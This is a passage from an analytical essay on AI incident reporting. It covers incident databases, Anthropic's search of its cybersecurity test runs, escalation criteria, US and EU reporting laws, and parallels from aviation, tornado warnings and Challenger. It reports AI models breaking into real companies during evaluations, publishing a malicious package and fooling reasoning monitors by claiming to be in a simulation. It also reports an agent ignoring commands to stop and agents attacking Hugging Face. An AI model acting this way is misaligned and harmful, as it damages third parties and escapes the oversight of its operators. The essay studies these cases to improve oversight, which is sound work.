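OpenAI could learn more by asking reviewers to apply the new criteria to every account it banned for violence in the year before the change, without telling them what the users did next. With help from the police and courts, it could then count how many of the users who would now qualify for a referral went on to hurt someone. In the example, about one in 39 of the additional referrals concerns an attacker, so 300 such cases should include seven or eight. If the 300 included none, the true rate would probably be below 1%, and the case for the lower threshold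 would be much weaker. The review would have to include every account from the period, because a selection of memorable ones would contain too many people like Van Rootselaar.

For each new referral, OpenAI would need to know what the police found, what they did, how long they took to respond and whether the visit itself did harm. The police might have found a weapon, a plan, another crime, a person in crisis or nothing. To count misses, OpenAI could check after every serious attack whether the attacker had an account, whether the automated system had flagged it and what the reviewers had decided. A company that didn't count misses could achieve an excellent success rate by reporting only the most obvious cases.

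OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to include "relevant data", but Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Counting referrals and bans shouldn't be difficult, since OpenAI already discloses on its *Trust & transparency* page that it made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

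The outcomes of referrals are harder to collect because the police hold that information, and OpenAI refers users to authorities in more than one country. OpenAI could send a short form with each referral, then publish the answers and the number of forms returned. If few forms came back, it would still be unclear whether the referrals worked, but the public would know how often OpenAI never learns what happened to the people it reports.

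## Incident counts and tests of the reporting rules

OpenAI's promised safety report will cover only that company and the users it noticed. Public databases of AI incidents cover the whole industry, but they depend on what journalists publish and editors have time to find.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, opened in November 2020. Its editors number each case and attach the news reports about it. The highest number listed in its *Large language model developers* is 1836. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that held about 18,935 incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm) in November 2026. The OECD monitor is about ten times as large, probably because software gathers its cases from the news and because it includes hazards.

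According to Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, the AI Incident Database's reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by October. The database issued 101 new incident numbers from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July 2026. The figure of 101 comes from Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the later ones come from its February, May and August 2026 editions.

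The count jumped to 148 partly because of what one editor looked for that summer. Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press for earlier ones. At least 15 of the 148 cases concern Kosovo, and without them the rise from the previous three months would be 22% instead of 36%. Some of the other new entries describe events from 2020 and 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

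Events counted as a single incident also vary in size. A fraud on a Florida couple who had lost their puppy counts as one incident, as do Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users and the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

MIT uses an AI model to sort the database's cases by cause and type of harm. Between 2021 and 2025, the share involving fraud and manipulation rose, as did the share caused on purpose, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or reliable enough fell. This could mean that AI is getting more reliable and criminals are using it more, or that journalists no longer consider chatbot mistakes newsworthy. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that compares incidents with editors' interest in AI rather than with how much people use it.

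### CSET's six mechanisms

Collected cases are better evidence of how harm happens than of how often it happens. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), CSET's report on the database, sorts the routes to harm into six mechanisms. Three involve intent, as when a developer builds a system to do harm, a user misuses a system that its developer meant for something else, or an attacker makes a system misbehave. In the other three, nobody intends the harm, but the system fails, the people supervising it fail to correct it, or it does harm because of how it fits into the setting where it is used.

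Hoffmann calls the last of these integration harm. Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. This delay could have occurred even if the system had identified every gunshot correctly.

CSET's researchers had already annotated more than 200 incidents, recording the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. Hoffmann derived the categories of mechanism from patterns that recurred in those sequences of events. Hoffmann then tested the categories on 200 randomly selected incidents, because the original incidents were not a random selection and the database had since grown by more than half. AI failures contributed to 89 of these incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or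 built a harmful one.

The random sample implies that AI failures play a part in roughly 38–51% of the database's cases. It cannot correct for cases missing from the database, and Hoffmann expects integration harm to be underrepresented because it makes dull news. For the same reason, I would put little weight on Hoffmann's conclusion that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Simple systems have done a lot of harm, but they have also been used for longer and in more places. Comparing their risk with that of advanced models would require knowing how much people use each.

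### The missing small events

Incident databases mostly leave out small events that came to nothing, so they can't show how often such events grow.

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite commands to stop. This probably became news partly because of Yue's job. Nobody knows how many other agents ignored an instruction to stop that week, or how many of those did damage. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but a journalist is unlikely to hear about an agent that found a password and didn't use it.

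From May to July, the database added 11 cases about agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. If there were 11,000 comparable small events in those months, one in 1,000 grew into a recorded case, but if there were 11 million, only one in a million did. The database is equally consistent with both rates, though an operator would respond to them very differently.

### Anthropic's search of its own test runs

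A company that keeps complete records can count incidents more accurately. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six of the runs. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and it broke into real organisations.

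In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them, at a security company, leaked credentials that Claude used to get further into that company's systems.

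Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Four of the six hit the same company, so it may be fairer to count three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 16,000 to one in 228,000, even if the search missed nothing.

A low rate per run can still mean frequent incidents for a company that does many runs. At a rate of one incident per 47,000 runs, there is a 19% chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs, and a million runs would produce about 21. These figures assume that the connection stays open. Closing it would prevent far more incidents than making each attack somewhat rarer.

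The rate also depends on which runs go in the denominator. Anthropic searched the runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but has not published how many actually had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those runs was about one in 170.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found them while preparing records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

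Those four incidents took place in seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. The drop from one in 23,500 is almost no evidence about Claude's behaviour, because most of the added transcripts presumably gave it no reason to attack anyone.

Even the wider search may have missed some cases. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like. It tested a newer set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation, and the monitors, like the model, treated those claims as true.

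The victims would not have supplied the missing count, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found the transcripts in the Opus 4.7 case on 24 July and disclosed the case on 30 July, which is the date on the AI Incident Database's entry.

The review still doesn't show what share of small events grow. To show that, Anthropic would also have to publish how many runs reached the internet and did nothing harmful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that the summer's disclosures varied in how much detail they gave, and asks what a standard form should contain. The number of harmless escapes would be useful to include.

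### A desk test of escalation criteria

A company that finds an incident needs a rule for deciding whom to tell. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for incidents that may need an international response and applies them on paper to ten real incidents. Each incident could end in one of three ways. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

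The assessor applies eight criteria in order. The first two remove incidents that AI did not help to cause and those in excluded fields such as military use. Under the third, the assessor escalates three kinds of case before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and a developer's loss of control. The fourth is whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor can judge them together. The fifth is the type of harm and its severity on a five-level scale. The sixth is whether containing the incident requires international coordination, and the seventh is whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The eighth is whether the incident was a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere.

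| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-backed espionage using Claude | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Combined harm of many images |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Combined harm to many users |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Shared cause, international spread, irreversible effects |
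| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Shared cause, international spread, irreversible effects |
| Exposed database at Moltbook | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting | Discard | Military use |
| Credible warning that a company did not pass on | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

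The paper's appendix identifies the last case as Incident 1375, OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The paper discards it on the grounds that ChatGPT was a place where someone could have spotted the danger, not a cause of the attack. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, and if a court agrees, the case would pass the first filter. Discarding it may be reasonable for an international system, since one country's police could have handled it. But a national reporting rule with the same first filter would not cover a company's failure to pass on a warning.

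Some of the results depend heavily on judgement. The deepfakes and the psychological harm had to reach severity level 4 to be escalated, and Gomez and colleagues say both did once they considered the cases as a group. They also say that neither got above level 3 in any single category of harm on the scale's numerical descriptions, and that the framework has no way to add up categories. A stricter assessor might therefore have escalated three incidents instead of five.

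The test also contains no harmless cases, so it can show which incidents the criteria miss but not how many false alarms they would cause. A rule that escalated everything would have caught all ten incidents. Gomez and colleagues chose both the criteria and the incidents, and they suggest that others repeat the exercise.

### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* compares existing laws with its own criteria. The resulting criticisms therefore rest on reading the laws, not on applying them to the ten incidents. The paper describes four patterns that can cause an incident to go unreported.

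The most serious problem is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The developer might discover the theft within an hour and never learn what the thieves did with the weights. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and its effects. International health rules already work this way, requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

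By the cost-loss rule, a precaution that takes little effort is worth taking even when the probability of danger is low. Requiring confirmed harm before a company must report amounts to setting that probability at 100%, though a report may take only a few hours of work. Requiring a report for every flagged transcript would also be useless, because Anthropic's first scan flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each incident, and no government office could read them all. It makes more sense to require a report once the company has checked a warning sign and confirmed that something dangerous happened, such as a model getting out of its sandbox, whether or not anyone was hurt.

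Judging each event separately causes a second problem. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. One image might rate a severity of 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rate millions of them together at 4 or 5. The Chinese dating apps were similar, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. A rule that judges events separately is especially likely to miss cascades, where every step can be minor. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. An AI law could do the same, but someone would have to decide how close in time and cause two events must be to be combined, and a company might see only its own share of them.

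Some thresholds are also hard to apply. The EU AI Act covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer can't readily detect such breaches in a log. California sets its threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those numbers are clear, but much harm falls below them. The EU's financial rules use lower figures that a firm can check quickly, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

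Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If their distress counts as an incident, the incident is always under way, and constant alerts about it would be no use. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual changes instead. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean roughly 70,000 more people a week. But companies define these categories differently, and a steady rate may already be too high.

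Better reporting rules for developers would still miss cases that developers cannot see. Gomez and Machado note that some state influence campaigns left no sign in any AI company's systems, so intelligence agencies and journalists had to find them.

### What the laws require

Two American states and the EU have written reporting rules for advanced AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

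| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU code of practice | Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models that sign it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches |
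| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours |

Sidhu and colleagues quote California's four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, and only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York originally had its own definition of an incident but has adopted California's.

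The EU requires less certainty about the cause. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and its first report may be incomplete. The harm must usually have already happened. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act's separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most advanced models. The code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches also covers the theft of a model's weights, so it is the closest of these rules to what Gomez and colleagues recommend.

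New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, as the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* emphasises, but the two periods start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Under the governor's memo on the New York bill, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that takes three weeks to make that determination could therefore report later in New York than in California. New York's financial regulator could narrow this gap because it has broad powers to write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

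On a plain reading, the American definitions would have missed most of the cases in which AI companies' own models or users caused alarm this year. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury in Anthropic's four incidents, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so only the deception clause might have applied, and that is open to dispute. Tumbler Ridge involved eight deaths but no stolen weights or loss of control, and it fell well short of California's threshold for a catastrophe.

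Reports with deadlines this long are also unlikely to stop an attack in progress. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so even a report due within 24 hours could have arrived too late. The reports are more useful for warning other companies. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start its own search two days later, and Anthropic began notifying victims on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents.

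Reporting quickly can make a report less accurate. Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a misaligned model. In September the company concluded that Claude had discounted strong evidence that its targets were real, and said the company should not have made such firm claims about what Claude believed. A first report should probably stick to what happened and who may be affected, and leave the explanation for later. New York's form is suitably short. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, companies will have to give the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether the event involved their internal use of a model.

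The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency office to publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. The reports may contain very few cases, and a low number would be hard to interpret because the definition excludes most near misses and the office will not know how many runs or users the companies had.

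### Protection for employees who report

An employee may know about a danger long before a company has to report anything. SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The protection applies even if nobody has been hurt. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

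The protection also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something odd may not qualify. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring might have struggled to show a specific danger, because their warning was that the company would fail to notice dangers. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, the state can pass employees' reports to other agencies, which could help when one office has only part of the evidence.

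The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former employees, who may know as much about a test as permanent staff. People who report must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and the report must concern a breach, so an employee who reports a dangerous practice that no rule forbids could be left unprotected.

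New York's act appears to have no equivalent section, so employees there would rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In both states, members of the public, including outside researchers, can report critical safety incidents directly to the authorities, but the office that receives the report still has to get the company to act.

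## How warnings from few people have fared in other fields

The law can protect employees who report a danger, but they still have to decide to speak, and somebody has to believe them. Research on both steps long predates AI agents, and some of it covers thousands of cases.

### Waiting for somebody else to report

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are slower to report an emergency when they think others have noticed it too. Students sat alone in small rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. A speaker on one recording mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Each student believed that they alone could hear this, or that one or four others could too, and had no way to find out what those others were doing.

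| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the voice stopped | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

By the time the voice stopped, the victim was about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one. Only one listener has to act, and if five people each have a 31% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, compared with 85% for a single listener. But reports came later with five listeners. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having reported, while none of the students in groups of five had. The samples were small. The 31% is 4 students out of 13, so the true chance that at least one of five listeners reports could be anywhere from about 38% to 99%.

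The students who stayed in their rooms cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping, but were still undecided when the experiment ended. Students in the larger groups also said that the other listeners had made no difference to them. An operator who asks staff whether they wait for each other to act may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

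Later research confirms the effect on average but finds that it depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping, though less so when the situation was dangerous. In one experiment described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those watching alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those watching with others. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly than less dangerous ones. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other.

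Like the small thin man, most early signs of an AI incident, such as an odd file or an unexpected network scan, don't look like an emergency. An alert sent to a whole team also gives each member a reason to think somebody else is handling it. Colleagues can at least ask each other, which Darley and Latané's students couldn't do. Sending each alert to one named person would probably also help, though none of these experiments tested that.

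### Near misses that look like successes

People who notice a problem may draw the wrong conclusion when nothing bad follows. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed differently from both.

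In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is mild, which could justify taking more risk, but they seem to have been responding to the feeling of having got away with it.

In later work quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The first, more reassuring view is much more common, according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*.

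Managers may be able to help their organisations recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. The agency was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The study was observational, so other changes at NASA over those two decades may explain part of the link.

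### Tornado warnings and false alarms

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By the cost-loss rule, a one-in-four chance of a tornado easily justifies a few minutes in a shelter. But people may stop taking shelter after several false alarms, and tornado records are among the few that let researchers test this using data on deaths rather than opinions.

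Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States with different false alarm rates. With other factors held constant in a statistical model, expected deaths from a tornado were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher in areas where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

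That effect is large, but the measure is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) measured behaviour more directly in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by interviewing people within a month of a real warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Oddly, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought it had.

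By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to act. Trainor and colleagues also cite earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found no harm from false alarms. The effect is therefore probably real for tornadoes in some places, but it would be rash to apply the 12–29% figure to security staff, who see far more alerts and usually learn which were false.

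American forecasters seem to have acted on the concern anyway. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made residents less responsive, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the service then met its false-alarm target in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed its targets for detecting tornadoes and for warning people at least 13 minutes ahead. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but other researchers think forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

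The gain from that trade was modest. The target allows 71% of warnings to be false, or about 2.4 false alarms for each correct warning, compared with three at 75%. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning times affect casualties about equally, so the service could not save lives by improving one at the expense of the other. Better detection would avoid the choice, but an alarm's operator usually can't improve detection just by moving the threshold.

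### School attacks that classmates stopped

The US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 averted plots against American schools from 2006 to 2018. Friends and classmates most often noticed what the plotters were saying, and many plots failed because a friend or classmate told an adult. These warnings worked because they reached a teacher, parent or police officer with the power to search a bag or question a suspect, which students lack.

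Before they happened, the school attacks that went ahead looked surprisingly similar to the averted ones. An earlier study by the Secret Service and the US Department of Education examined 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of them, at least one other person had known of the attacker's idea or plan, and that person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling. In 59%, more than one person had known. The difference seems to be that in the averted attacks somebody reported what they knew, as Darley and Latané's experiment would suggest.

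The comparison is weaker than it looks because neither study includes plots that nobody reported and the plotter abandoned. Some of the 67 plots might never have been carried out, and the number of students reported by classmates over an angry joke is unknown. The studies show that peers often know about a plot. But they can't be used to estimate how likely any one tip is to be right, and neither can OpenAI's referrals to the police.

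The 2021 study also cautions that removing a student from school does not remove the danger and may leave the school with less contact with that student. Banning a violent user from a chatbot likewise does not remove the danger, and may leave the chatbot's operator with less contact with that user.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that the United pilots reported the mistake to their company, which warned its other pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

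Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, gives a slightly different account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the American pilots' association AOPA. She says United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, but that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. In both accounts, the warning existed but never reached the TWA crew.

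The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. Pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. By 2017 NASA was receiving 94,302 a year. Changes in institutions rarely come this close to an experiment, but NASA's scheme also had strong promises of immunity, so the change of recipient may not explain the whole increase.

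Several features seem to encourage people to keep reporting. NASA removes names before it publishes anything, and according to Connell it has never revealed who sent a report. Pilots who report can avoid some penalties for unintentional mistakes, but about 42% of reports involve no broken rule. Crimes, deliberate unsafe acts and accidents get no protection. At least two analysts read each report. In return, the scheme provides a monthly bulletin for pilots and alerts about urgent hazards. By around 2002 it had issued about 4,000 alerts from 558,000 reports, or one for every 140, so most reports did not have to justify an alert on their own.

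A good reporting system doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the reports. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reviewed 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings there between October 2021 and December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the NTSB found 15,214 close encounters between an airliner and a helicopter, about one for every 62 take-offs or landings. In 85 of these, roughly two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

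According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB's chair said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) finds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. The Daily Record's *Fatal midair collision in DC result of ‘multitude of errors’, NTSB says* (2026) adds that a recommendation to move the helicopters away from the airport dated from a near miss in 2013.

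Each of the 15,214 encounters ended safely, so someone reviewing them one at a time could easily have concluded that the route worked. It took a count to show how often the margin was thin. The number looks more damning in hindsight, but two very close encounters a month at one airport should have been enough to justify reviewing the route, and a review would have put nobody at risk.

### Four warnings with different endings

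The following cases had very different outcomes. In each, it helps to ask whether the observer had evidence others could check, whether they had the authority to act, and whether a response was available that took little money or effort.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, and found a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker in. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. Freund had no authority over XZ Utils or Linux, but anyone with the right skills could inspect the files he pointed to, and several of the organisations that distribute Linux went back to an older version almost at once. By then the compromised version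 had been public for about five weeks and had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer who had to judge an alarm from a new Soviet early-warning system, which reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. It later emerged that satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov had little evidence that anyone could check in the minutes available, and he later described his decision as at best a 50-50 guess. He could decide what to report but had no authority to launch anything, so nobody can know whether a different report would have led to war.

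The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had more evidence. On the evening of 27 January 1986, staff at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below about 12°C, because cold might stop the rubber seals in the boosters' joints from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. It was about 2°C when Challenger took off the next morning. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

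The Challenger engineers had checkable evidence but didn't present all of it. They focused on flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched on warm days. The official inquiry also included the flights without damage. All four launches below about 18°C had damage in the type of joint that later failed, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because it is easier to choose 18°C as the dividing line after seeing the data.

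Those seven flights were also near misses that managers had treated as successes. Seven safe returns with damaged seals are statistically compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 35% per flight. A delay would have been embarrassing and fairly expensive, but minor compared with losing a crew.

In late December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor in Wuhan, saw the same unusual pattern in the lung scans of an elderly couple and their son. She reported it through her hospital, and health officials began to investigate within days. On 30 December, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at another hospital, shared a laboratory report that listed the SARS coronavirus. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, passed the warning on to a private group of former classmates. Ai's hospital reprimanded her, and the police reprimanded Li, who later died of COVID-19.

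Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia on 31 December and closed a market linked to many of them the next day. But Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January, and the city locked down three days later. The doctors had scans and test results that others could check, although the laboratory had named a related virus instead of the new one. They had no authority beyond their departments. Masks for hospital staff and a frank warning to other doctors would have cost far less than closing a city of 11 million people.

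*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimates from a model that starting the same measures one week earlier would have reduced China's cases by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86% and three weeks earlier by 95%. These estimates do not show that the doctors' evidence justified taking those measures on 30 December.

### Whether the three conditions explain the outcomes

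| Case | Checkable evidence | Authority to act | Cheap response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Yes | No, but the people he told had it | Yes, an older version | Attack stopped early |
| Petrov | Very little in time | Yes, over his own report | Yes, waiting | False alarm dismissed |
| Challenger | Yes, but partly presented | No | Yes, a delay | Seven deaths |
| COVID-19 | Yes for the outbreak, less for its spread | No | Yes in hospitals, not for a lockdown | Pandemic |

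An easy first response existed in all four cases, so it can't explain why they ended differently. Checkable evidence doesn't explain it either, since Petrov had the least and his case ended well. Authority fits the outcomes best, but only if Freund counts as having it. He counts here because the Linux distributors listened to him. If they had ignored his message, the table would list him as another outsider without authority, and authority would seem to explain that outcome too.

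With only four cases, even a perfect match between a condition and the outcomes would be weak evidence. If the three conditions had nothing to do with the outcomes and each was as likely to be present as absent, the chance that at least one would match all four outcomes would be 1 − (15/16)³, or about 18%. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each case ended, and answers of "partly" make it easier to fit the table to the outcomes.

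Other cases fit less well. At OpenAI, all three conditions held after the 27 June alert, but the run continued. Zhang had no special authority, yet her report started an investigation. The three conditions therefore don't guarantee a good outcome, and a warning can get a first response without meeting all of them.

Petrov's case counts as a success only because there were no missiles. If the attack had been real and he had made the same decision on the same evidence, historians would list him among the people who ignored a warning. The known cases also suffer from selection bias, because people rarely write about an engineer who objected to a launch that then went well.

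A fairer test would start from a complete set of warnings, such as every objection raised before a launch or every report to a software security team in a given year. People who did not know the outcomes would rate the evidence, the authority and the burden of responding. Another group would then check what happened. Until somebody runs such a test, the three conditions are more useful as a list of things for an operator to arrange than as an explanation of how past warnings fared.

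### Speed and the cost of a pause

These fields differ in how long people have to respond and in what they can do with the time.

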